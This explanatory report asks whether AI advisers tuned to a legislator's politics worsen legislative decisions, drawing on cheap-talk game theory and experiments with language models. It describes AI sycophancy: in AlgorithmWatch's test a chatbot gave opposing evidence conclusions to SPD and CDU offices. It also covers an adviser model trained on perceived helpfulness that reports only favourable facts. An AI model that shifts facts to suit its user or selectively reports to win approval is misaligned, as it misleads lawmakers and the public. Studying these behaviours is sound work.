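# Whether AI advisers tuned to a lawmaker's politics make collective decisions worse

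## The question, its terms and how lawmakers use AI advice

Members of a national legislature may vote on farm subsidies one day and satellite licences the next. They face far more subjects than they can master, so they depend on staff, party researchers, civil servants and lobbyists to explain what each measure would do. In the past few years, many members and their aides have also begun to consult chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. A chatbot often has clues to the user's politics, and its answers to political questions can shift to match.

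This report examines whether a legislature, committee or other deciding body makes worse decisions when each member's AI adviser fits that member's politics. Such an adviser may leave a single member better or worse informed, but laws are passed by majorities, and the effect on a group need not equal the effect on one member multiplied by the number of members. Much of the reasoning comes from mathematical models of slanted advice and of legislative committees, which economists and political scientists have built since the 1980s. The evidence comes from experiments with language models and with people.

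### One bill and two of its voters

Suppose a chamber of 101 members must vote on a bill that would subsidise the wages of people hired after more than a year out of work. Nobody knows how many of the subsidised jobs would be new, because employers might take the money for people they would have hired anyway. Before the vote, each member privately asks an AI adviser what the bill would do. One member, Ito, likes the bill's purpose and would support it if at least 30 per cent of the subsidised jobs were new. Another, Berg, worries about the cost and wants at least 60 per cent.

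The *state* is the unknown fact on which the best decision depends, here the share of jobs that would be new. A *signal* is imperfect information about the state, such as a trial in one region which found that 45 per cent of the jobs were new. The trial may have been small, or the region unusual. Ito's *prior* is what she believed about the share before she got any advice. She is the *principal*, the person the adviser serves.

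*Bias* has a narrower meaning in these models than in everyday speech. It is the distance between the decision the adviser wants and the decision the principal wants when both know the state. If the chamber were setting the subsidy rate, and the facts made Ito's ideal rate 40 per cent of the wage and her adviser's 50, the bias would be 10 percentage points. Theorists often choose units so that the principal's best decision equals the state, θ, and the adviser's equals θ + b, where b is the bias. An adviser with b = 0 can still be badly mistaken about θ.

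Saying that an AI system "wants" something is shorthand. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, point out that a language model has no ordinary interests, so it is not restrained by concern for its reputation, which helps keep a human adviser honest. The models of advice apply as long as training and instructions push a system's answers toward some decisions and away from others.

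Most of what an adviser tells Ito is *cheap talk*, meaning advice that the adviser loses nothing by giving and that she cannot check. Whether she should believe it depends entirely on the adviser's aims. If the adviser would call the bill effective whatever the trial had found, the word "effective" carries no information and Ito should ignore it. She can safely follow the advice if the adviser would call the bill effective only in cases where she would want to vote yes. The best outcome for her is *full revelation*, in which she can learn everything the adviser knows from its message.

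### What "tuned" can mean

People use "tuned to a principal's politics" for three different things, and a good deal of argument about political chatbots runs them together.

An adviser has *shared aims* with Ito if both would make the same decision once they knew the facts. Such an adviser has zero bias and applies her 30 per cent threshold. If the share of new jobs turned out to be 10 per cent, it would advise her to vote no, and she would agree if she knew the same facts. A party that built an assistant around its own manifesto would be aiming for something like this.

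An adviser and a principal have a *shared leaning* when both incline to the same side before any news arrives, because they hold similar priors or set a similar bar for acting. Shared leaning and shared aims often go together, but an adviser can have one without the other. Suppose an adviser is as hopeful about the bill as Ito is, but would back it even if only 10 per cent of the jobs were new. If the true share is 20 per cent, the adviser favours the bill and a fully informed Ito does not. Another adviser might share Ito's aims but not the leaning, because it applies exactly Ito's threshold but starts from a much gloomier guess.

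*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to shift its answers toward what the user believes or wants to hear. The system need not be trying to influence the bill. A sycophantic system that has the trial result might tell Ito that about 65 per cent of the jobs were new and tell Berg that the figure was 25 per cent.

Holding the evidence fixed and changing the user separates sycophancy from shared aims. An adviser that serves each member's aims gives Ito and Berg the same figure, 45 per cent, and then recommends a yes to her and a no to him, whereas a sycophantic adviser changes the figure. Both behaviours are *political tailoring*, meaning any change in a model's political answer that results from the user's known or inferred politics. An experiment that records only the final recommendation cannot distinguish them. Real answers will often fall between the two. For example, an adviser might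 give both members the right figure but choose different caveats for each.

### What would count as a worse decision

When a chamber chooses a quantity, such as a subsidy rate, the natural measure of a bad decision is its error, the gap between the rate chosen and the right rate given the facts. Theorists usually square the gap, so a miss of 20 points counts four times as much as a miss of 10. When the chamber votes yes or no, they measure how likely a majority is to vote correctly. If members have different thresholds, one workable definition of the correct result is what the same 101 members would have decided if they had all known the state.

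Members' expected welfare weighs each outcome by its likelihood and by how much members gain or lose from it, so it can favour a different choice from the count of correct votes. Suppose the wage bill has a 90 per cent chance of doing modest good, worth 1 to each member, and a 10 per cent chance of wrecking the budget, a loss of 20 to each. A chamber that always passes such bills is right nine times in ten but loses an average of 1.1 per member (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20), while one that always rejects them is right one time in ten and loses nothing. Advisers that removed members' caution would therefore raise the share of correct votes and leave the members worse off. All of these measures are based on members' own aims, so a chamber can score well on them and still pass laws that hurt people outside it.

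Disagreement is not among the measures, because members can disagree without either being mistaken. If the true share of new jobs is 45 per cent and everybody knows it, Ito still votes yes and Berg still votes no. Advisers could get them to agree only by misleading one of them or changing what that member cares about. Members may also disagree because each has seen different evidence. Such disagreement is useful because each can tell the other something new. Agreement can be a worse sign than disagreement, because if all 101 advisers run on the same model and that model misreads the trial, the members will agree and be wrong together. These are *correlated errors*, mistakes that tend to occur together because people rely on the same or similar sources.

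Whether tuned advice makes decisions worse also depends on what it replaces. Compared with no AI at all, even a slanted adviser may give a busy member facts she would never have met. Comparing it with a neutral AI, which gives every member the same account whatever their politics, isolates the effect of the tuning. But a member who gives up a chatbot goes back to partisan staff and lobbyists, so they are probably the most realistic comparison. A tuned adviser could easily do worse than the neutral system and better than the lobbyist. A listener can correct for a slant she knows about, and Lucau and Voicu identify an advantage of human advisers here: a politician can look at an aide's track record, affiliations and commitments, but cannot inspect what went into a model's training.

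A neutral adviser can also be wrong. The Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research arm of the US Congress, told a House hearing in June 2026 that fewer than 3 per cent of 3,000 AI-generated bill summaries met its accuracy standards, according to Legis1. Its parent body, the Library of Congress, had asked in March for an extra $5.4 million for an AI platform to support the service's work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). If it works, that platform may be the closest Congress gets to the neutral adviser in the comparison.

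### What legislatures do with AI

Legislatures have adopted AI quickly, but reporters and researchers have mostly documented access, workload and mistakes. Very little of what they have recorded is relevant to political tailoring.

According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Implementing AI in parliaments*, 88 per cent of parliaments report using AI. This is the broadest figure, and it comes from preliminary data that the Union gathered for a 2026 report. Much of parliaments' AI use is clerical. COSAC, the conference of EU parliaments' European affairs committees, surveyed its members for its *45th Bi-annual Report*. Of the 19 chambers that explained what their tools were for, 11 mentioned transcription and five mentioned processing legislative work, such as sorting amendments. Twenty-four of 33 reported saving time in drafting or research, which is closer to advice. Asked about risks,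 26 of 33 named accuracy or reliability. The other categories ranged from data protection to budgets, and none covered answers that change with the user's politics. Only seven of 36 chambers had trained members as well as staff.

The most detailed evidence comes from the United States. Both chambers of Congress have cleared Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House has also cleared Claude, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post investigation based on more than two dozen interviews and on internal policies. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and roughly half are in use. Senate officials were assessing the risks of about 40 further tools in April 2026, according to Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026). House guidance forbids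 staff to give chatbots constituents' data, generate deepfakes, or use AI for personnel decisions or to finalise legislation. Most of the staff the Post interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which they had been enforced.

Some members consult these systems much as Ito does. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives across Alabama. Representative Mike Flood, while working on a housing bill, asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying single-family homes. Senator Angus King used a phone during a hearing to ask Claude about wind and solar capacity. King said in *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* (Bobic and Larreal, 2026) that it is very useful for data but that its analysis needs care. In Sweden, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson disclosed in August 2025 that he regularly sought a "second opinion"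 on political questions from ChatGPT and the French chatbot LeChat, according to a news story syndicated on Youboox. Staff use AI more than members do. One congressional subcommittee used it to suggest hearing witnesses and help write their questions. Amber Hulse, a South Dakota state senator with no full-time staff, uses it for policy research, speeches and bills.

A few AI tools are designed to help one political side pursue its shared aims. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) describes how the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, used a system it calls the Byrd Bot to prepare a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts. The bot drafts text to fit the Byrd Rule, a Senate limit on what certain budget bills may contain, and the group expects it to help Republicans pre-empt Democratic challenges.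 In October 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced 83 AI assistants that would take notes for members of parliament and suggest how they should react, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania’s AI minister ‘pregnant’ with 83 children, PM says*. The assistants were intended for members of the ruling Socialist Party, according to The Express Tribune's *Albania’s AI minister to ‘give birth’ to 83 digital assistants* (2025). The government expected them to be working by the end of 2026, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*.

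One Democratic aide told the Post about a less formal effort to feed a chatbot the boss's past statements so that it could write in the same voice. If anyone in the office then asked the chatbot for advice, it would already have a full record of the boss's opinions. The House's version of Copilot, by contrast, refuses requests to criticise parties or politicians, but it could still give Ito and Berg different figures for new jobs.

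Members seldom announce that they have used AI. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on parliamentary texts from before the chatbot era and on AI-written versions of them, then applied it to 4,209 UK written statements and 13,565 Swedish motions from 2021 onward. It flagged at least one paragraph as AI-like in 15.5 per cent of the UK statements from the first four months of 2026 and in 9.4 per cent of the Swedish motions from the 2025–26 session. It also flagged 2.4 per cent of UK statements from 2021 and 1.0 per cent of Swedish motions from 2021–22, nearly all of which predate public chatbots, so those figures approximate its false-alarm rate. When the researchers classified whole texts instead of paragraphs, the latest shares fell to 2.1 per cent for the UK and 6.5 per cent for Sweden. None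 of the texts disclosed AI use. The researchers found no significant differences between parties, according to Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026). UK written statements normally come from ministers, so the UK half of the study reveals less about ordinary MPs than that headline implies.

Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* finds that AI use has spread widely in Congress, largely as staff move between offices, and that it has not changed the bills members propose. AI-written speeches, however, were substantially more socially progressive, even after controls for the speaker's ideology. If that is right, the model shifted speeches toward its own default, which is the opposite of tailoring them to the speaker. But speeches are public, and a member's private exchanges with a chatbot may be quite different.

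The best-known problem so far is in legal drafting. On 17 August 2026 Owen Dahlkamp reported in Politico that AI-drafted bills were straining the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into legislative text. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) recounts that Dahlkamp spoke to eight current and former officials who have worked with the office, and that a person who had advised it on AI said its lawyers take longer to repair an AI draft than to write the bill from scratch. The office already had little spare capacity. It prepared 30,494 bills in the previous Congress, and 58 per cent of its 78 attorneys have served for less than a decade.

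These small errors can matter a great deal. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* gives the view of Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, that AI cannot determine whether a pot of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Some drafts define "state" as only the 50 states, which would shut the District of Columbia and tribal nations out of a federal programme. Such mistakes would spoil either party's bills, and here a second reader caught them, but nobody else checks the advice Ito gets in private. According to the same article, staff who have AI write their proposals no longer learn the issue as deeply. An office that knows less about a bill is less able to check what its adviser says.

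### Six models and fifteen Romanian bills

Lucau and Voicu tested language models on something closer to an advisory task. They collected 15 Romanian legislative proposals on labour law, criminal law and administrative procedure, each with its official explanatory memorandum, the document that sets out the reasons for a bill. They gave six models a structured description of each proposal and a fixed prompt to act as a Romanian legislative expert and write the most likely memorandum. Each model did this five times per bill, producing 450 outputs. Another language model then compared these with the real memoranda and scored them from 1 to 5 on overall closeness, coverage of the official arguments and agreement on specific facts.

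| Model | Closeness | Argument coverage | Factual alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

The top three models are level on closeness and score about one and a half standard deviations or more above the rest. Newer models have since overtaken all six. Closeness varied with the kind of bill, averaging 4.53 for proposals that carried out EU directives or amended procedure and 3.93 for one that earmarked money for a particular religious institution. On bills with that sort of local political history, the models gave plausible reasons that were not the actual ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the widest gap between coverage and factual accuracy. It gave the right kinds of argument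 but added invented article numbers or wrong dates. Lucau and Voicu call this a competence trap, because a fluent and well-organised answer discourages the reader from checking it.

The scores probably overstate how well the models did. The judging model never gave less than 3, and longer answers tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.56 between length and closeness). A deeper problem for judging AI advice is that the benchmark was the official case for each bill. A high score means that a model predicted that case, which doesn't show that it can predict whether the bill would work.

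Lucau and Voicu conclude that the main risk to legislators is ignorance of context, more than any stable ideological lean. Their experiment cannot settle this because it did not measure lean. It also gave every model the same prompt every time, so the user's politics never varied.

### Ministers, officials and a reversed answer

The work nearest to the running case is AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, which looks at how government officials in Germany, Switzerland and the UK use chatbots to form their views. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that scrutinises automated systems, found the practice hard to document. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots. He said he gives one his loose thoughts, asks for structure and two or three more ideas, reflects, and repeats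 this four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots as minister. In the UK, *New Scientist* obtained the prompts of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. There were seven, including a question about why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The UK government rejected broader requests as vexatious.

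AlgorithmWatch also ran small tests with prompts like those officials might write. In one, a model rated the strength of an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 when the prompt attributed it to an economics institute at ETH Zurich, and at 0.58 when the prompt attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The model treated the mismatch between source and argument as a reason for doubt. Many people would conclude the opposite, that an argument must be strong if it has persuaded its usual opponents.

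Another test comes close to measuring whether Ito and Berg would hear the same facts. The prompt cast the user as a policy analyst preparing for a Bundestag committee hearing on AI regulation, with two emails to answer, one from the office of Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD and one from the office of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU. Both offices asked what the evidence most strongly supported and said they wanted to be evidence-based and to acknowledge uncertainties. The model told Esken's office that the case for strong regulation was better supported and Merz's office that the case against sweeping regulation was, both times with medium confidence.

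This looks like the sycophantic pattern, in which the finding itself changes with the listener, but the emails differed in more than the sender's party. Esken's office wrote that it supported strong regulation and feared market concentration, while Merz's wrote that it feared compliance costs. The model may have followed those opinions, or the different considerations each email raised, and ignored the party labels. The prompt also told it to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. AlgorithmWatch adds that similar changes sometimes did not reverse the finding, and that the chatbot sometimes pointed out that the request presumed an answer. A cleaner test would change only the sender's party in the email.

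## How much an adviser reveals when its aims differ from the decision maker's

Ito can learn something from an adviser that wants a bigger subsidy than she does, but the adviser can't credibly tell her everything it knows. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much information such an adviser can convey, and its model is still the usual starting point for theories of slanted advice.

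To fit the model, suppose Ito alone sets the wage subsidy, at any share of the wage from 0 to 1. Before hearing advice, she thinks every rate is equally likely to be the right one, θ. Her adviser knows θ and sends her a cheap-talk message before she picks a rate y. Her loss is (y − θ)² and the adviser's is (y − θ − b)², where b is the adviser's upward bias. Ito knows b. The two agree about which facts call for a higher subsidy.

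### Why she cannot believe an exact figure

Suppose the adviser reported θ exactly and Ito believed it. If the facts called for 0.40 and the bias were 0.10, the adviser would do better to report 0.50, because Ito would then choose 0.50, the rate it prefers. Ito could subtract 0.10 from whatever she heard, but then the adviser would report 0.60. Whatever amount she subtracts, the adviser does better by adding that amount plus its bias to θ. Ito therefore cannot get exact reports from an adviser with any bias above zero.

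A vaguer vocabulary can remain credible because it makes exaggeration risky. Suppose the adviser uses only two words, "low" when θ is below some cutoff t and "high" when it is above. If Ito hears "low", she knows only that θ lies between 0 and t, so she picks the midpoint, t/2. If she hears "high", she picks (1 + t)/2. The adviser can no longer nudge her up by ten points. It has to choose between two rates that may be far apart, and when θ is well below t, the higher rate overshoots even the adviser's own target.

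The vocabulary holds together if the adviser is indifferent between the two words when θ is exactly at the cut. With squared losses, that means its favourite rate there, t + b, must lie halfway between Ito's two choices:

t + b = ½ [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ − 2b.

With a bias of 0.10, the cut is at 0.30, and Ito chooses 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser that sees θ = 0.25 would like 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the adviser truthfully says "low".

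The cut between "low" and "high" sits below the middle of the range to offset the adviser's temptation to say "high", so "low" covers a smaller part of the range and is more precise. Most people discount advice in much the same way, and take notice when a known enthusiast for subsidies says a small one will do.

### Counting the intervals

An adviser with a smaller bias can use more words, each covering one interval of rates. The adviser must again be indifferent at every cut, which makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. A 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains why. If two neighbouring intervals were equally long, Ito's two choices would be equally far from the cut between them, and the adviser, which aims b above the cut, would prefer the upper one. To make the adviser indifferent, the average of the two choices must rise by b. The lower choice is fixed, so the upper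 one must rise by 2b. Because the upper choice is the midpoint of its interval, the top of that interval must rise by 4b.

If the lowest interval has length ℓ, then N intervals have lengths ℓ, ℓ + 4b, ℓ + 8b and so on, and they must add up to 1:

Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

N intervals are possible exactly when 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1, because otherwise the lowest interval would not have a positive length. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) shows that, in the notation used here, cut i is at i/N − 2bi(N − i), so the bias shifts every cut below the evenly spaced position i/N.

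Ito's expected loss is the variance that remains after she has heard the message. The state falls in an interval of length L with probability L, and within it the variance is L²/12, so the total is the sum of L³/12 over all the intervals. That works out as

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The 1/(12N²) is what would remain if the N intervals were equally long. The rest is the price of their being unequal.

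| Bias b | Intervals | Cuts | Ito's possible choices | Variance left | Typical miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact reports possible | – | θ | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.067, 0.300, 0.733 | 0.0159 | 12.6 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.150, 0.650 | 0.0308 | 17.6 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.050, 0.550 | 0.0608 | 24.7 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.500 | 0.0833 | 28.9 |

(The typical miss is the square root of the variance, in percentage points of the wage.)

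At b = 0.05, three intervals are possible because 2 × 0.05 × 3 × 2 = 0.6, which is below the limit of 1. Four would give 1.2. The adviser's three words remove about 81 per cent of Ito's initial variance of 0.0833. At b = 0.2, the adviser can still use two words, but "low" now covers only rates under 0.1. Ito hears "high" nine times in ten and chooses 0.55. The advice removes only 27 per cent of the variance. At b = 0.25, the boundary between "low" and "high" reaches zero. The adviser would say "high" whatever the facts, so Ito ignores the advice and picks 0.5.

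These biases are fractions of the range over which Ito is uncertain. If she already knew that the right rate lay between 0.30 and 0.50, a range of 20 points, an adviser biased by only 5 points would reach the 0.25 limit and could tell her nothing more. The more a decision maker already knows, the closer an adviser's aims must be to hers for the adviser to tell her anything new.

The adviser is also worse off, with an expected loss equal to Ito's plus b², as Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) note in *Noisy talk* for this version of the model. Ito allows for the bias, so her choices average 0.5 whatever vocabulary they use, and the adviser never gets the higher average rate it wants. Its bias only reduces the information Ito receives. Before learning θ, the adviser would want to promise to report it exactly, but it would break that promise once it knew θ.

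### What the result depends on

The table shows the best outcome at each bias. A worse one is always possible, even with identical aims. If Ito expects the adviser's messages to be noise, she ignores them, and the adviser then has no reason to make them meaningful. Crawford and Sobel show that, under further assumptions, both sides expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals, and theorists usually assume that they reach it. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) offers some support for that assumption. It restricts players to monotonic strategies, in which a higher state never leads to a lower message. Under a standard condition, only the equilibrium with the most intervals then survives the repeated removal of strategies that no sensible player would use, and players who keep adjusting to each other also end up there.

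In this model, shared aims help the individual principal. Ito's expected loss falls as the bias shrinks, and at zero bias full revelation becomes possible. This is an argument for an assistant built around her own party's manifesto. The model can't show the effect of shared leaning, because Ito and her adviser begin with the same prior.

Some of the model's harsher results are less severe under different assumptions. In a version by Blume and colleagues, messages are occasionally garbled. With a bias of 0.10 and one message in 126 replaced at random, the adviser can use three intervals instead of two, and Ito's loss falls slightly, from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Because Ito allows for garbling, she responds to low reports with a rate nearer the average. That rate is closer to what the adviser wanted, so it has less reason to exaggerate. With enough noise, some information gets through even at biases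 between 0.25 and 0.5. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi 2018) surveys other changes that can draw more information out of a biased expert, including several rounds of talk, repeated dealings in which the expert has a reputation to protect, and advice from more than one expert.

### A loyal adviser or a better-informed one

So far the adviser has known everything, and only its aims have varied. In politics, people who share a leader's aims often know less than officials who don't. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a loyal adviser, an expert, both or neither, at a small cost for each one consulted.

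The state θ is again uniform between 0 and 1, but now nobody sees it. The leader and the expert each get an independent yes-or-no clue that is yes with probability θ. If the right subsidy rate is 0.7, for example, each clue has a 70 per cent chance of being a yes. The loyal adviser gets the same kind of clue, but it is flipped with some probability. His bias is smaller than the expert's. The advisers report at the same time, and the leader knows both biases.

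An expert who wants a higher rate than the leader does, and whose clue was a no, can raise her decision by falsely reporting a yes. If the lie would raise it by more than twice his bias, it would overshoot his own target by so much that he does better telling the truth. If the increase would be smaller than that, he gains by lying. The size of the increase depends on what other information the leader has. When she has only her own clue and the expert's, his report moves her choice by 25 points, so he is truthful as long as his bias is no more than 12.5 points. With a third clue of equal quality, each report moves her choice by only 20 points, which lowers the limit to 10.

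Suppose the expert has a bias of 11 points and the loyal adviser's clue is almost as good as his. When the expert is the only adviser, he tells the truth, because a lie would move the leader's decision by 25 points and he gains only from shifts smaller than 22. When the loyal adviser also reports, a lie would move the decision by only about 20 points, so the expert would gain by lying and the leader can no longer believe him. She would be left with the loyal adviser's slightly worse clue in place of the expert's, so she does better without the loyal adviser. Her expected loss is 0.056 with her own clue alone and 0.042 with the expert's as well. All three clues would lower it to 0.033, but she cannot get honest reports from both advisers at once.

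This means the leader's choice of advisers changes twice as the expert's bias grows, provided that the loyal adviser's own bias is small and consulting takes little effort. At first she listens to both. Then she drops the loyal adviser, whose aims have not changed, to keep the expert honest. When the expert's bias passes 12.5 points, she dismisses him and takes the loyal adviser back.

Migrow and colleagues check whether the sequence still holds in richer versions of the model. If advisers may randomise, the leader can keep both for a while, with the loyal adviser sometimes misreporting so that his reports influence her less. For a range of biases she still consults only the expert, as long as advice costs something. The result depends on advisers caring only about the decision. Migrow and colleagues conjecture that if advisers also cared about their reputations, a second adviser would let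 the leader cross-check reports and would make honesty easier to sustain. *Advice and Competence* (2025) describes a trade-off between getting advice more often and getting more informative advice, which sometimes leads a leader to prefer an adviser of limited competence.

Migrow and colleagues give the examples of Barack Obama, who kept George W. Bush's defence secretary, Robert Gates, despite their differences over Iraq, and Jimmy Carter, who distrusted Washington and relied on associates from Georgia with no experience of national politics. They also argue that Boris Johnson should not have given Dominic Cummings, a loyal ally from the Brexit campaign, such a prominent role, because his presence discouraged others from giving honest advice. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because leaders hire and fire for many reasons and a test would require knowing what the officials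 knew and held back.

A chatbot that shared Ito's aims would be a loyal adviser she could consult with almost no money or effort. Any official who briefs her could assume that she will also ask the chatbot. Under this model, an official with slightly different aims would then have more reason to slant the briefing, because it would influence her less. I think the analogy is limited, because official briefings usually contain figures and documents that somebody can check, so they are not pure cheap talk.

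### Language models in the adviser's seat

All of this assumes that the adviser works out what its listener will infer and chooses its words accordingly. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this. They gave eight models the adviser's role in Crawford and Sobel's game, told each one the state, its bias and the payoff rule, and collected 39,569 messages at biases from 0 to 0.12.

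The models typically stated the true figure plus their bias instead of giving a vague answer. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. On a scale where 1 means that the message fully reveals the true figure, the models averaged between 0.82 and 0.96 at the positive biases, while the best equilibrium allows between 0.18 and 0.53. (The averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which too often ignored the required format.) Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference. When the prompt gave the number of intervals in the equilibrium, the four reasoning models gave the strategic answer, a correct interval, in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did.

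A listener who knows the bias can subtract it from the adviser's number and recover the state exactly. Even a listener who naively believes the inflated number does fairly well. At a bias of 0.12, her loss is about 0.014, compared with 0.035 in the best equilibrium, where the listener's justified suspicion forces the adviser to be vague. But the prompt gave these models their bias as a number. A bias that comes from training has no stated size, so Ito would not know what to subtract. The listener in the experiment was also a statistical program fitted to pairs of messages and true states, and with such a listener, vagueness would have left the models worse off than openness did. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the models would do when vagueness works to their advantage.

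### Advisers that learn from reward

A system can also become strategic without reasoning about anyone, if training rewards messages that lead to the decisions the system is meant to bring about. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) analyses such an adviser, a simple learning program that keeps a table of how much reward each message has earned in each state. It mostly sends the messages that have scored best and occasionally tries one at random. Its reward is the adviser's payoff in Crawford and Sobel's model. The listener always knows how the program currently chooses its messages, and she responds as well as she can.

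When aims are shared, the program learns to communicate even if its messages mean nothing at the start. Suppose it happens to use one message slightly more often in high states. The listener then responds to that message with a slightly higher decision, which earns more reward in high states, so the program uses the message in those states even more often. Calvano and colleagues prove that any outcome on which learning settles must be highly informative. With 21 possible states, it achieves at least 98 per cent of the gain from full revelation, and this minimum approaches 100 per cent as the number of states grows.

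In the main simulations, the adviser program never quite reached full revelation because it experimented by sending some messages at random. Since any message might be random, the listener hedges toward the middle, so even an adviser with no bias can learn to exaggerate to compensate. Reducing the randomness very slowly nearly always fixed this, but when aims differed, going too slowly made the outcome worse for the adviser.

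When the bias is not negligible, learning never settles on any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. In simulations at biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the program lumped the highest states together and described the lower ones almost exactly, in a code that kept changing. For each state, it came to use the message it had previously used for a higher one. Eventually the lowest message fell out of use, the listener came to read it as "about average", and the program began using it for middling states, which started the cycle again. Gordon and colleagues' monotonic strategies rule out this reuse, which may be why their players settle down and this program does not. Both sides did better on average than in the best equilibrium of the original model.

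This is less reassuring for Ito than it sounds, because she would have to notice every time the adviser's words changed meaning. Calvano and colleagues expect that a listener who lags behind these changes would learn less, and that communication might even collapse. Their program is also far simpler than a language model, and it learns from the listener's decisions.

### An adviser rewarded for seeming helpful

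Developers seldom see what a user decides, let alone whether the decision turned out well, but they can more easily measure what the user thinks of the answer. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) therefore models an AI adviser whose reward depends on the facts and the conversation but not on the user's eventual choice. Such an adviser has no policy bias in Crawford and Sobel's sense, since it gains nothing from a higher or lower subsidy. The paper's numerical example shows that its advice can still be worthless.

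A user chooses between a safe product, worth 0 to her, and a risky one with two features. Each feature is equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the other. The risky product is worth 2 if both features are good and −1 otherwise. Without advice, the risky product's expected value is ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 1 = −0.25, so she buys the safe one.

The AI knows both features but can mention only one, and it is not allowed to lie. Its reward for perceived helpfulness is how much the fact it mentions appears to improve the user's prospects, judged as if she had learned only that fact. Mentioning a bad feature earns no reward, because she would have bought the safe product anyway. A good feature appears to raise the value of the risky product to ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5, so mentioning it earns 0.5. The AI therefore mentions a good feature whenever there is one.

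When a user who understands this hears about a good feature, she learns only that the two features are not both bad. Three equally likely cases remain, and the product is worth having in only one of them, so its expected value is ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1 = 0. She therefore gains nothing from the advice, even though it is never false. If the AI had always reported the same feature, good or bad, its advice would have been worth 0.25 to her on average.

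A trusting user can end up worse off than with no advice. If the bad outcome is −1.1 instead of −1, the AI still mentions good features, and a user who takes them at face value still buys the risky product, but she now loses on average.

The same thing could happen with the wage bill if it needed both high take-up by employers and a large share of new jobs to succeed. An adviser trained to seem helpful might tell Ito only about whichever of the two looked promising, and a fact-checker would find no error. Matching the adviser's policy aims to hers would not help, because the distortion comes from when and how the training measures success. (An adviser can also earn good ratings by agreeing with the user, but economists model such sycophancy separately.) Immorlica and colleagues suggest that developers could instead wait until users have acted on the advice before asking how satisfied they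 are. That is practical for advice about buying a product, but the effects of a wage subsidy may take years to appear.

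## When an adviser who leans the same way is more useful than a neutral one

Crawford and Sobel's model leaves open whether Ito, who leans toward the bill before any news arrives, gains from an adviser that leans the same way. Calvert (1985) argued in *The value of biased information* that a rational politician may do better with a like-minded adviser than with the neutral one most people would recommend, because the like-minded adviser's "no" can change her vote when a neutral "no" can't. This result holds even if the like-minded adviser is no easier to consult and slanted advice has no value of its own.

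### Four advisers and one vote

Suppose the wage bill is good if at least 30 per cent of the subsidised jobs would be new, and Ito is 80 per cent sure that it is good. She minds passing a bad bill as much as losing a good one, so she votes yes whenever she thinks the bill is more likely good than bad. With no advice she votes yes and is right 80 per cent of the time. Her adviser can tell her only "yes" or "no".

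A neutral adviser judges 75 per cent of good bills and 75 per cent of bad ones correctly. If it says no, Bayes' rule gives her new belief that the bill is good:

(0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 0.57.

She is less confident but still votes yes. She would also have voted yes if the adviser had said yes, so its advice is of no use to her.

Now take an adviser that shares her leaning. It says yes to 95 per cent of good bills and to 60 per cent of bad ones, which makes it a poor filter. But if it says no, her belief becomes

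(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40) = 0.33,

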